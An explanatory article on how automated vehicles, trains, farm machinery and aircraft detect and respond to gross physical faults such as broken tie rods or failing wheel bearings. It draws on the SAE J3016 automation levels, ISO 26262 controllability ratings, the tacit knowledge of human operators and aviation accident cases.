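# How autonomous systems detect and respond to gross physical faults without human common sense

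## What counts as a gross physical fault

Autonomous systems such as driverless cars, mining trucks and spacecraft sometimes break while working. For example, a wheel may come off or a steering joint may snap. A person at the controls usually recognises damage on this scale at once, even without having been told that it is a fault. An autonomous system detects only the conditions that its designers defined, gave it sensors for and linked to a response, or that a learned model can infer from data.

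*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), also known as J3016, is an SAE International engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In one of its examples, a car is driving itself in stop-and-go traffic at level 3, so the person in the driver's seat need not supervise it but must be ready to take over. The left front tie rod breaks. This link holds the wheel at the angle set by the steering, and without it the wheel can swing on its own. The person feels the car pull sharply to the left, takes over and steers it onto the shoulder. The example includes no request for help from the system, and the definitions do not require one for a failure of this kind.

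SAE International's *J3016* (2021) replaces the broken tie rod with a tyre blow-out as its level 3 example, and mentions the tie rod only as something that a driver at levels 0 to 2 should notice. (ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically the same document, issued as an international standard.) The idea has since become more prominent. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September, includes a one-line description of level 3 under which a human must drive after an alert "or evident vehicle malfunction". The tie rod is still the more useful example here because an ordinary car has no sensor on its tie rods, whereas many cars have tyre-pressure sensors, which could in principle let a system detect a blow-out.

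### Fault, failure and gross physical fault

A fault is an abnormal condition in a component or structure that can make the system fail. A failure is the loss of a required function. When a tie rod fractures, the fracture is the fault and the loss of steering at that wheel is the failure. The failure can come months after the fault, as when a crack grows slowly in a part that still works, or at the same time, as when a part breaks suddenly.

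SAE International uses "failure" more loosely. Its term "DDT performance-relevant system failure" covers any malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the dynamic driving task (DDT), the real-time work of steering, controlling speed and responding to traffic. A failure is evident if a person notices it without watching for it, and the standard example is a broken tie rod.

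"Gross physical fault" is a working term that no standard defines. It means large physical damage or malfunction that an ordinary operator would recognise without instruction, such as a detached wheel. Because the definition relies on human recognition and specifies no signal, threshold or time limit, nobody could program it into a vehicle as it stands. The term also differs from "evident failure", which depends on what a particular observer can sense from where they are. If a driverless taxi loses a wheel with nobody aboard, that is still a gross physical fault.

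Regulators face a similar problem when they decide which breakages a manufacturer must report. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) is a proposal circulated through the United Nations body that hosts international vehicle rules. An ADS, or automated driving system, is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task at levels 3 to 5. The proposal would change the description of a reportable failure from "failure in an actuator used by the ADS" to any hardware failure that compromises an ADS feature's ability to perform the entire driving task. Read literally, the existing phrase excludes the tie rod, which is a passive link that an actuator pushes. The replacement would include it because it defines a reportable failure by its effect, whichever part broke.

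### Who has to notice

Three of the six automation levels matter for this question. They differ in who drives and in who has to notice that the car is broken.

| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who should notice a broken vehicle part | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A driver, who supervises automated steering and speed control | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The ADS | The person ready to take over | Normally that person |
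| 4 | The ADS | The ADS | The ADS |

At level 3, the ADS and a person share the job of handling faults, which a human driver would do alone. SAE International makes the ADS responsible for detecting its own failures and asking the person to intervene if it fails. The person is responsible for failures in the rest of the vehicle, including those that "do not necessarily trigger" a request, such as a broken body or suspension component. At level 4, the occupants are passengers who need not respond to anything. A passenger who feels a wheel wobbling may still ask the vehicle to stop, but the design cannot depend on this for safety.

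The response often ends in a minimal risk condition. The 2016 edition described this as a condition that a person or an ADS may bring the vehicle to, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The 2021 edition made it "a stable, stopped condition". Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop in its lane or leave the traffic first, and the notes also allow for an automatic return to a depot. At level 3 the person decides whether a minimal risk condition is necessary, while a level 4 system must be able to reach one by itself.

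### Monitoring and being receptive

SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity as ways of finding out that something is wrong. Monitoring means sensing and processing data in real time to operate the vehicle, which both people and machines can do. Receptivity is "an aspect of consciousness", a person's ability to reliably turn their attention to a stimulus. Someone who hears a fire alarm was probably not monitoring it, and a user who notices a trailer hitch falling off may never have been monitoring the hitch.

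A level 3 user therefore has no duty to check the suspension. The standard assumes the user will notice the breakage without looking for it, but it does not require users to notice every failure. In another example, the glass falls out of the left side mirror while the ADS is driving on a free-flowing highway. The user does not notice and has no obligation to. The 2016 edition explained that the failure "is not apparent", and the 2021 edition added that the missing glass does not adversely affect the driving of the ADS. The addition was sensible, because the first reason alone would also have excused a user for missing a serious fault that is invisible from the driver's seat.

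Under the working definition, a gross physical fault has to be both recognisable and large, so the broken mirror does not count. Anyone who looked at the empty housing would know that it was broken, but the damage is small and the automation drives just as well without the mirror.

In this vocabulary, a machine cannot be receptive. At level 4, automated detection and response take the place of receptivity, as the brake caliper example shows. At level 2, a malfunctioning caliper makes the car pull slightly to the left during braking. The driver sees the car drifting from its lane and either corrects it or switches the automation off. At level 4, the ADS has to detect the same deviation, correct the vehicle's position and change to a restricted "limp-home" mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

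Lane-keeping controllers constantly correct for crosswind and the slope of the road. A system that only corrected the pull in the example would stay in its lane and keep driving with a bad brake. To enter limp-home mode, it must also work out that the vehicle is causing the deviation. J3016 does not explain how, and does not need to, since it is a taxonomy and "not a safety standard", according to the 2026 edition's scope statement. Its examples assign roles and are not evidence that any particular level 4 vehicle can detect a faulty caliper.

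Level 3 has a different kind of gap. Vehicles may have what ISO/SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, a last resort that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. It applies when the person has failed to respond to an ADS request for a prolonged period, or when an event is so catastrophic that the ADS can no longer control the vehicle's motion at all. Neither condition holds if a suspension part breaks while the person is asleep, but the ADS can still steer to some extent and issues no request. Under these definitions, the only safeguard left in that case is the sleeping person's ability to sense the vehicle's motion.

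The 2021 edition extends the assumption further by allowing a level 3 vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat, provided that a remote user can be receptive to evident failures as well as to requests. The level 3 blow-out example depends on what the edition calls a "kinesthetic cue", the feeling of the car pulling to one side. A remote user gets no such cue unless the system is built to transmit it.

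### How a missed fault becomes a dangerous command

A missed fault causes harm only through what the controller then commands or fails to command. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, defines four types of unsafe control action, which are commands or omissions that are hazardous in their context.

The controller can fail to give a command that the situation requires. If the tie rod breaks at motorway speed, for example, the ADS might never slow the car. The controller can also give a hazardous command, such as accelerating to overtake with one front wheel swinging free. It can give the right command at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The ADS might brake only after the car has crossed into the next lane, or turn towards the shoulder before it has slowed at all. Finally, the controller can stop a continuous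 command too soon or continue it for too long. The ADS might release the brakes at walking pace because the car seems to be tracking straight again, or hold a steering correction after the pull has gone.

Much depends on the word "context". Holding 100 km/h in the middle of the lane is correct for a sound car and dangerous for one with a broken tie rod, and the software may be working exactly as written in both. The level 3 division of roles complicates matters further. An ADS that keeps driving after the tie rod breaks has stayed within its assigned role, and whether its silence leads to a crash depends on the person feeling the pull. (ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates the likelihood that people will avoid harm in such cases under the heading of controllability.)

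The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) commissioned research that applied STPA and two other hazard analyses to steer-by-wire systems, where electronic signals replace the mechanical connection between steering wheel and road wheels. The research produced five safety goals for the vehicle and 81 functional safety requirements for the steering system. Those requirements cover far more than gross damage, but they give some idea of how much has to be written down for a single subsystem. For automated lane centring, NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment Automated Lane Centering ALC System Appendices* contains tables that map unsafe control actions to hazards.

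### Where the category ends

Subtle wear does not count as a gross physical fault. A thinning brake pad or a slow leak from a damper is a fault, but finding it takes a measurement or a trained eye. A subtle fault can become gross as the damage grows. Wheel nuts that are working loose can at first be detected only with a wrench, then cause a wobble that any driver would feel, and finally let the wheel come off. The caliper that pulls the car "slightly" to the left is a borderline case, which reasonable people could classify either way.

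Perception errors in a working vehicle are not gross physical faults either. SAE International describes a level 4 vehicle that stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras and sees that it is an empty bag. Nothing on the vehicle is broken. A failed radar is a hardware fault, and J3016 counts it as a system failure, but a passenger would not know it had happened. It becomes a gross physical fault only if anyone would recognise the damage, as when a collision tears the sensor off its mount.

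Hazards outside the vehicle are harder to separate from physical faults, because the right response can be the same. SAE International lists flooded roads, glare ice and white-out snow among conditions that a human driver could not manage either. Even a level 5 system, which has no built-in limits on where or when it can drive, would pull over and wait. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, issued a recall in 2026 over flooded roads. Under this definition, the recall concerns an outside hazard, because driving into the water is an error of perception or judgement that occurs while every part of the car still works.

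If the water then gets into the drive motor or its electronics and the car loses power, the car has a gross physical fault, which the occupants would notice at once. One event can involve both a hazard outside the car and a fault in it, so a reporting form should let people report both. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists hardware issues, weather conditions and road surface or traffic conditions as separate causes, and asks manufacturers to enter all that apply.

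The two stages of the flood differ in whether the abnormal condition leaves with the vehicle. When the car backs out, it leaves the flooded road behind but takes the water in its motor with it.

An object trapped under the car is the most awkward case for this test. A fallen branch wedged beneath the floor moves with the car, drags on it and may foul the steering or a brake line, and an ordinary driver would hear the scraping and stop. It therefore makes sense to treat the branch as a gross physical fault from the moment it lodges there. On a strict reading there is no fault, because no component has broken, so this stretches "abnormal condition in a component or structure" to include something stuck to the structure.

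When something is under the car, the right response depends on what it is, even though the case counts as a gross physical fault either way. Creeping to the shoulder may be reasonable with a branch, as it often is with a broken tie rod. The same manoeuvre is an unsafe control action when a person is under the car, as a pedestrian was in the 2023 collision involving a Cruise driverless taxi.

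## What people notice without being told

A driver who takes over after a tie rod breaks may never have heard of a tie rod. The driver relies on implicit knowledge that nobody supplied as a set of rules and that most drivers would struggle to write out. A designer has to replace each of its four parts separately: senses that the machine may lack, expectations about how a working machine behaves, knowledge of what damage does, and knowledge of what the task is for.

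### One smoking wheel bearing

A wheel bearing is a ring of balls or rollers, packed in grease, that lets a wheel turn freely. If the grease leaks out or dirt gets in, metal rubs on metal and the bearing heats up. The remaining grease starts to smoke. Eventually the bearing can seize, or the wheel can come off.

When a wheel bearing is failing, the driver may hear a rumble that rises with speed, feel a vibration in the floor and steering wheel, smell burning grease, and see smoke in the mirror. A typical car measures the speed of each wheel for its anti-lock brakes, but it has no temperature sensor at the bearing and no sensor for smell. A driverless car adds cameras and other sensors, but most of them point at the traffic.

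A driver who notices smoke or an odd noise still has to judge whether it signals a fault, since vapour can rise from wet brakes on a cold morning and tyres hum on coarse concrete. They judge from what they expect. They know roughly how this car sounds on this road, and that smoke does not normally come from one wheel. A departure from normal is enough to worry them, even without a description of a failed bearing.

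The driver uses causal knowledge to interpret the departure from normal. Friction produces heat, heat destroys the grease, and less grease means more friction, so driving on will make the fault worse. After a long descent, the driver might suspect hot brakes instead, and could get out and check whether one wheel is smoking or all four. The driver also understands that a single damaged part can cause the rumble, the smell and the smoke.

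Finally, the driver knows what the trip is for. Someone going to buy groceries will abandon the errand, but will not stop on a level crossing or in a tunnel, because the reason for stopping is to keep people safe. They may also avoid parking a hot wheel on dry grass. An ambulance driver whose bearing is in the same condition might reasonably keep going if the hospital is 300 metres away.

An operator can have some of these parts without the others. A car with a thermometer at each bearing but no causal model could log a high temperature and keep driving. A remote supervisor may have an experienced driver's expectations and causal knowledge but never smell the fault.

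### Which senses operators use

Railways provide some of the most direct evidence, because dispatchers keep written records of what goes wrong. *The use of human senses by train drivers to detect abnormalities* draws on dispatchers' descriptions of disruptions to identify which senses drivers used and in which situations. Drivers detected abnormalities by sight, hearing, touch and smell, and used sight most. (Touch here means the whole somatosensory system, the body's sense of contact and movement.)

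*Challenges with Driverless and Unattended Train Operations* (Jansson, 2023) used delay logs to sort what drivers do during unplanned events into six tasks: detecting, reporting, inspecting, adjusting, managing passengers and responding to train orders. Detecting abnormalities was the most common task.

These records are biased because a dispatcher can only write down what somebody noticed. They show that drivers sometimes smell a fault, but not how many faults drivers failed to smell. A driver at the front of a long freight train is badly placed to notice smoke from a wagon several hundred metres behind, so railways also put sensors beside the track. Jansson found that freight trains were ten times more likely than passenger trains to trip a trackside alarm, and that alarms were more frequent in colder regions during winter. The driver still has a role after such an alarm, which is one reason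 the thesis questions whether every line and train type suits a high degree of automation. It concludes that on-board sensors are needed, but that turning their data into an accurate assessment of the fault is the harder problem.

In three linked studies of the Helsinki metro before its planned automation, researchers also concluded that drivers anticipate, observe, interpret and react to events around them, as well as operating the train and its doors (*Hidden roles of the train driver*, 2011). The studies are good evidence of the range of drivers' work, but they did not measure how reliably drivers detect anything.

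The evidence from farm machinery is more mixed. *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, reviews research on what a farmer would need to supervise a driverless machine remotely. Earlier work found that people operating tractors with seeding equipment look at seven areas, including the ground ahead, the planter and the cab displays. To find out what operators learn by looking, researchers mounted cameras around a crop sprayer and showed ten video clips to 29 people with at least two years' experience operating one. For each clip, the operators described what they saw and what they learned from it, and rated its importance.

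The operators preferred views of the spray boom and its nozzles, the field ahead, and the sprayer from above. They could use these to check for blocked nozzles, drifting spray and wet ground ahead. They also tended to describe whatever was most prominent in the frame. The designer of a remote display therefore partly decides what its user will notice, whereas an operator in the cab can turn and look at something unexpected.

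In an earlier simulator study that Mann and colleagues describe, remote supervisors spent only 30% of their time watching live video. The video gave them a sense of security, but they did not typically use it to detect malfunctions and relied mainly on gauges and dials. Sight may still matter for finding damage, because a simulator can produce only the symptoms its makers programmed, and a real sprayer can break in ways that no gauge covers.

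There is limited evidence that operators can hear problems developing in a machine. Many people who work with machinery believe a good operator can, but Mann and colleagues call the information behind this belief "anecdotal". They cite a simulator study in which sound cues improved monitoring of the machine but not steering. Their own experiment classified sounds from three normal operating modes of a combine harvester with 88 to 100% accuracy, but it included no faults, and all the recordings came from one crop under the same conditions.

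### Can this knowledge be written down?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. He thought this was because we rely on details without attending to them. A driver who feels a rumble through the seat pays attention to the wheel, and hardly any to the pressure on their back.

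An engineer could take the claim to mean that nobody can write such knowledge down, or only that writing it down takes a lot of work and the person who has the knowledge is a poor source for it.

Polanyi's own example of cycling favours the second reading. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he pointed out that most cyclists cannot explain how they stay upright, and then explained it for them. When a bicycle starts to fall to one side, the rider steers towards that side along a curve that suits the speed and the angle of lean. In a steady turn, the radius r of the curve is approximately

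r = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of lean. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At twice the speed it is about 117 metres.

Polanyi argued that nobody learns to ride from this formula. But a control program can use such equations, and engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves by steering. The sociologist Harry Collins similarly argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that a rule can be useless as an instruction to a person and still be enough for a machine.

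Polanyi noted that witnesses could help the police assemble a likeness of a face from pictures of noses, mouths and other features, which communicates some of what they know. But witnesses cannot explain how they judge whether the likeness is right. Software has now learned to recognise faces from examples, and its developers cannot extract a usable rule from it either. A machine can therefore acquire an ability that nobody has put into words, though learning to spot damage this way has its own problems.

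If operators cannot fully describe what they know, asking them for a list of requirements will miss some of it. Mann and colleagues summarise a survey of the farming community about what a remote display for a sprayer should show. At least 75% of respondents recommended items such as engine temperature, oil pressure and hose leakage. Neither the resulting list nor the respondents' extra suggestions included vibration, sound or smell. The survey's structure may have steered people towards things that a display can easily show, but the omission is also what we would expect from Polanyi's argument. Watching operators work helps to capture what they leave out. In the Helsinki research, for example, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* combined interviews with field observation.

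Polanyi's claim is stronger when applied to context. An engineer can write a rule that stops a car when a bearing overheats, then add exceptions for tunnels, level crossings and dry grass. Each exception is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can show that the list is complete. Cummings and Ryan's early critique of driverless cars, *Shared Authority Concerns in Automated Driving Applications*, calls the automation "inherently brittle" because it can account only for what its programmers specified. Polanyi's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that operators or engineers could ever list every gross fault, though it does not show that any particular one is impossible to define.

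### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc burst in the inner engine on its left wing. Fragments tore through the wing and the underside of the fuselage, damaging about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), reconstructs what the aircraft displayed to the crew and how they responded.

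The A380's electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) continuously checks the aircraft's systems. When it detects abnormal conditions, it displays a warning and a procedure for each, starting with the most important. Airbus expects the crew to complete each procedure before starting the next. After the engine burst, there were so many procedures that the crew took about 50 minutes to complete the initial ones.

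The investigation supports the claim that the crew declined further fuel transfers, but not the broader claim that the pilots overruled a confused computer. They had begun moving fuel as part of the engine-failure procedure. When multiple fuel-system messages followed, they decided against any more transfers because they were unsure that the fuel system was intact. They also could not jettison fuel because the damage had disabled the jettison system.

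By the time they prepared to land, the crew had plenty of evidence of the damage from sources other than ECAM. They had heard two loud bangs almost together and felt the aircraft yaw slightly. Air traffic control had passed on reports that residents of Batam Island had found aircraft parts. The second officer had walked into the cabin, where a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out a fuel leak visible on the entertainment system, which was showing the view from a tail camera. From the lower deck, the second officer then saw a trail of fuel about half a metre wide coming from beneath the left wing.

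Transferring fuel makes sense only if the tanks, pipes and valves can still hold and direct it. The displayed procedures dealt with individual system conditions, but the crew could treat the fuel messages as effects of a single event, an engine that had thrown metal through the wing, and question whether the fuel system was still intact. Their caution was sensible, although it does not prove that another transfer would have caused harm. The damage had already reduced the system's ability to move fuel.

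The crew's causal reasoning was less successful with the hydraulics. The A380 has two main hydraulic systems, green and yellow. The visible damage was on the left, where the green system was, and the two engines on the right, which powered the yellow system, were still running. So when ECAM displayed a yellow-system message, the crew wondered whether ECAM was malfunctioning. They checked the engine and hydraulic pages, talked it over, decided that a malfunction was unlikely and carried out the procedure. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message the crew saw matched the aircraft's actual condition.

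A message can be valid but of little use. ECAM repeatedly displayed an advisory about low oil in the engine that had burst. Anyone who knew about the burst would expect the engine to be low on oil, and would have more urgent problems to deal with.

The crew also tested how the aircraft handled before leaving the holding pattern, and again each time they changed its configuration for landing. Much of what looks like common sense here was training. The ATSB concluded that the crew had followed standard procedures and practices. Two check captains were also on board, which brought the number of pilots in the cockpit to five, with about 72,000 flying hours between them. Their performance is a demanding standard for an automated system, and it would be misleading to expect the same from an ordinary operator.

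Even this crew didn't realize after landing that one of their engines was still running, despite its noise. They had tried to switch off all the engines, and all but one of the cockpit displays had gone blank. When the fire commander asked them to shut down the outer left engine, the first officer replied that they already had, and the commander had to tell him again that it was still running. Debris had cut the wiring that controlled it. The engine ran for about three hours, until firefighters drowned it with foam.

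### When people miss the damage

In three other accidents, the crew knew almost at once that something was wrong, but did not know what had happened to the aircraft.

American Airlines flight 191 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago on 25 May 1979. The engine tore away with the pylon that held it to the wing and severed hydraulic lines. This let the outer slats on that wing retract. Slats are panels along the front edge that allow a wing to fly more slowly without stalling. The pilots could not see the wing from the cockpit, and the separation had cut power to the captain's instruments and to the warnings about the slats and the approaching stall.

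The crew knew an engine had lost power, and they followed the procedure for that, which called for a climb at 153 knots. With its slats retracted, the left wing stalled at 159 knots. The DC-10 had been climbing at up to 172 knots, and it rolled over as the crew slowed it down. All 271 people on board and two on the ground died. A controller had seen the engine come off and radioed the crew, but they did not reply.

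El Al flight 1862, a Boeing 747 freighter, lost both engines from its right wing after leaving Amsterdam on 4 October 1992. The inner engine broke away and knocked off the outer one, and the wing's front edge was extensively damaged. The crew reported that they had "lost" engines three and four, a word pilots normally use for engines that have stopped producing thrust. They probably did not know that the engines had fallen off. The inner engine is out of sight from a 747's cockpit, and the outer one is hard to see. Investigators never found the cockpit voice recorder, so nobody can be sure what the crew believed. The crew lost control as they slowed to land, and the aircraft hit an apartment complex, killing 43 people.

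At Kegworth, the crew had much better cues. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737. The pilots felt severe vibration and smelled smoke, but they shut down the right engine, which was healthy. The captain associated the smoke with the right engine because of how he understood the air-conditioning system. When the crew throttled that engine back, the smoke and vibration happened to ease, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. The left engine's vibration reading was at its maximum, but the gauge was small and neither pilot took in the reading.

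The captain told the passengers that the right engine had been giving trouble. Several passengers and three of the cabin crew had seen signs of fire on the left, but nobody told the pilots. The left engine failed completely on the final approach, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

The Chicago and Amsterdam crews could not see the damage, and their knowledge of how a normal aircraft flies on fewer engines misled them about what speed was safe. The Kegworth crew could feel and smell the fault, but they were wrong about its cause, and what happened in the next few seconds seemed to support their explanation. Investigators study flights that end badly, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often people misread damage, but they show that experienced professionals can misread it even when it is enormous.

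Recognising that something is wrong is much easier than diagnosing it. Diagnosis often matters less in a car, because slowing down and stopping is a suitable response to a broken tie rod, a smoking bearing or a loose wheel. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent response, and its safest speed depends on what has broken.

When a standard requires an automated system to notice damage as well as a human would, it matters who is observing, as it does with J3016's evident failures. A controller on the ground saw what the Chicago crew could not, and passengers at Kegworth saw what the pilots missed. Where a standard needs numbers, researchers can measure what people notice instead of assuming it. *Train Driver Visual Performance* did this for obstacles by recording how quickly 18 active train drivers in a simulator responded to cubes 90 or 180 centimetres across. A similar experiment for gross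 faults would also have to reproduce the vibration and smell.

The result would also depend on what the person had been doing beforehand. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from the European research programme Europe's Rail, includes a desk-based analysis of Swedish drivers whose trains would largely drive themselves. It finds that the move to supervision exposes them to boredom, fatigue, loss of skill and too little work. In the driving studies that Cummings and Ryan review, people in highly automated cars were slower to recognise critical problems and to react to emergencies. When the bearing starts to rumble, a driver who has been steering already has their hands on the wheel, while a level 3 user may be watching a film.

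## Where design and inspection rules rely on a person noticing

Until recently, vehicle designers and regulators could assume that every vehicle had a driver, and many of their rules depend on that driver to notice a fault and deal with it. Some rules do this explicitly, such as the US regulation requiring truck drivers to check their brakes before setting off. In car design, engineers often make this assumption in a risk rating, which the people who later automate the car may never see.

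### How ISO 26262 gives credit for a driver

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers pair each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how much time the vehicle spends in that situation, not how often the part breaks. E4 means more than 10% of operating time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how likely the driver or other people nearby are to avoid the harm.

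Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which governs how rigorously the manufacturer must design and test the system. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but engineers can get the same answers by adding the three numbers, as long as none of them is zero. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

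If an electric brake booster, which multiplies the force of the driver's foot, cuts out in ordinary traffic, the brakes still work but the pedal becomes very hard to press. A collision could kill someone (S3), and cars spend much of their time in traffic (E4), so the integrity level depends on how many drivers the engineers expect to cope.

| Controllability | People expected to avoid harm | Sum | Integrity level | Hardware failures that must be harmless or covered by a safety mechanism |
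|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B | 90% |
| C2 | 90 to 99% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C | 97% |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D | 99% |

This is an illustration, not any manufacturer's actual rating, but it shows how much difference the driver makes. At ASIL D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation. The target is ten times looser at ASIL C and the same at ASIL B, where it is only a recommendation. In a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each run for 5,000 hours a year, the D target would allow about one such failure every 20 years, and the B target about one every two years.

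Engineers assign the controllability class partly by judgement. In the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), functional safety engineer Helen Monkhouse calls these assessments subjective and recalls "lively debates" with colleagues about whether a driver could control a given situation. She adds that even a driver still present may be slow to regain control after automated driving.

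If there is no driver at all, nobody can press the pedal harder. The manufacturer built the booster to ASIL B on the assumption that 99% of drivers could cope, and adding sensors and a computer to the car does not change the booster. But if engineers repeat the analysis with nobody able to intervene, controllability becomes C3 and the required level becomes D. The same part is now two levels short of what the vehicle needs. (A pedestrian might still jump out of the way, which counts towards controllability, but it would be hard to justify a C1 rating on that basis.)

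The ADS could instead take over the driver's part, for example by detecting that the car is slowing less than it should and commanding extra pressure from a second pump. Engineers would then have to specify, build and test this function, whereas the original design relied on the driver to press harder.

A tie rod has no controllability rating, because it is purely mechanical and ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems. The car's functional safety analysis may therefore omit the expectation that a driver will feel the car pull to one side and steer it to the shoulder.

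### The implicit controllability pitfall

In *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe how developers can overlook this dependence on a driver. They focus on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

When engineers analyze the hazards of a conventional vehicle, they assume that a competent driver is available to react to equipment malfunctions, which generally lowers the integrity that components must have. Full automation removes the driver, so the automation must supply every capability the engineers attributed to one. A company that fits an automation kit to another manufacturer's vehicle may not have access to the hazard analysis, and so may have no practical way to find out which malfunctions its kit must handle. Where the vehicle's engineers relied on a driver to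 justify lower requirements, the safety case is insufficient unless the kit has comparable abilities.

The step about access is the most open to challenge. A car maker that automates its own vehicles can consult its own hazard analysis, although a supplier may hold some of the details. The other steps apply to any company that removes the driver.

Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the necessary responses are probably obvious, but warn that "obvious" is in the eye of the beholder. They list interventions that designers have assumed a driver will make, some of which they have experienced themselves:

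- pressing hard on the brake pedal after power assistance fails
- controlling the vehicle after a tyre blow-out
- choosing a path after debris has badly damaged the windscreen
- pumping the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system times out after heavy use on a slippery surface
- steering by ambient light or starlight while stopping, after the headlights fail at speed
- trying to limit the effects of propulsion power that nobody commanded

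Some of these faults are easier for a machine to handle than for a person. A car with lidar, which measures distances with its own laser light, can detect the road without headlights, and its sensors do not depend on a clear windscreen. Developers have also demonstrated automated trucks that stay under control after a blow-out. But headlights help other people see the car, and debris that breaks a windscreen can break a sensor too. A burst tyre and a shattered windscreen are not electronic malfunctions, so even a complete ISO 26262 hazard analysis would not cover them.

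All six interventions also begin with the driver noticing something. For example, a driver pumps the brakes because the car is not slowing as expected. If an ADS commands a deceleration but never checks whether the car achieves it, nothing triggers a different response.

Koopman and colleagues write that, for a thorough safety argument, developers must obtain the original controllability assumptions or reverse-engineer them. Developers must then show that the automation can do what the assumptions require, or find another argument for safety. Where the assumptions are unavailable, Koopman and colleagues recommend two remedies and say that a prudent team should use both.

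One remedy is to analyse the vehicle from scratch. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply prompts such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each function and ask what would happen. Koopman and colleagues expect teams to struggle in particular with whether they can safely assume that the vehicle will deal with the worst malfunctions without help from the automation.

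The other remedy is to treat defects reported in comparable production vehicles as credible malfunctions, because they have already happened. Examples include a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction, uncommanded acceleration, brakes that respond late and headlights that go out. Koopman and Fratrik's list of vehicle faults is another starting point. This remedy takes little effort and is hard to dispute, but it works best for faults that alarmed someone enough to report them. Faults that drivers routinely compensate for without thinking may go unreported.

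### Does the rating become too strict?

Suppliers have the opposite worry. In *Controllability and Driving Automation*, an SAE technical paper, Shah and Ibarra (2025) object that the present classification imposes needlessly strict requirements on parts that contribute nothing to driving automation. These parts have the same functions and can fail in the same ways whether or not the vehicle drives itself. But when no human can intervene, engineers who follow the existing definitions have to assume the worst case, an uncontrollable hazard. If they classify the hazard another way, they no longer conform to the standard. Shah and Ibarra say this raises development costs and makes it harder to reuse existing parts.

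They suggest updating the definition of controllability to cover situations in which no human can intervene. The new definition would have to work for vehicles with and without automation, and keep the principles of the original so that it did not accidentally introduce new risks.

Shah and Ibarra agree with Koopman and colleagues that the present rating depends on a human. Koopman and colleagues fear that developers will keep taking credit for a driver without replacing the driver, while Shah and Ibarra fear that developers will lose that credit even when the car doesn't need a driver. The second concern is reasonable because, if a lidar-equipped car can stop safely in the dark, it makes little sense to treat a headlight failure as uncontrollable just because nobody is in the driver's seat.

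Even when a part fails in the same way as before, the consequences depend on what happens next. A brake booster fails identically in a human-driven car and a driverless one, but only the first has someone who can press the pedal.

An ADS could reasonably be given credit for controlling a malfunction, but that credit should be harder to earn than a driver's. One electrical fault could disable both the booster and the computer that is supposed to compensate for it, but it would not disable a driver. A C1 rating also assumes a varied population of drivers, nearly all of whom would cope. Vehicles running the same software lack that variation, so a flaw that causes one to fail could cause the whole fleet to fail in the same situation.

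ISO 26262 already allows a partial solution called decomposition. Engineers can divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each of which meets a version of ASIL B. An existing booster and a separate backup might together satisfy the requirement, which would let the supplier keep its part. The engineers would still have to show that the two are sufficiently independent, which requires knowledge of the vehicle's wiring, power supplies and software that the maker of an automation kit may lack.

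### How aircraft analyses credit a pilot

Aircraft designers also rely on human intervention, but they have to document it. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, examines what this means for electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Under the industry's usual guidelines, analysts consider each way a function can fail and describe how they expect the crew to respond and how the failure would affect the crew, the other occupants and the aircraft. US regulations also require designs to alert the crew to dangerous equipment failures so that they can take corrective action.

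An explicit assumption is easier to check than one built into a controllability score, but it can still be wrong. After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked SAE International committees to address human responses in safety assessments. Neogi and colleagues report that manufacturers study crew reactions, sometimes with pilots in simulators, but that the industry has no well-established agreement on how to validate assumptions about those reactions or how much evidence is enough. Past experience is a poor guide when a new aircraft gives the pilot a new role.

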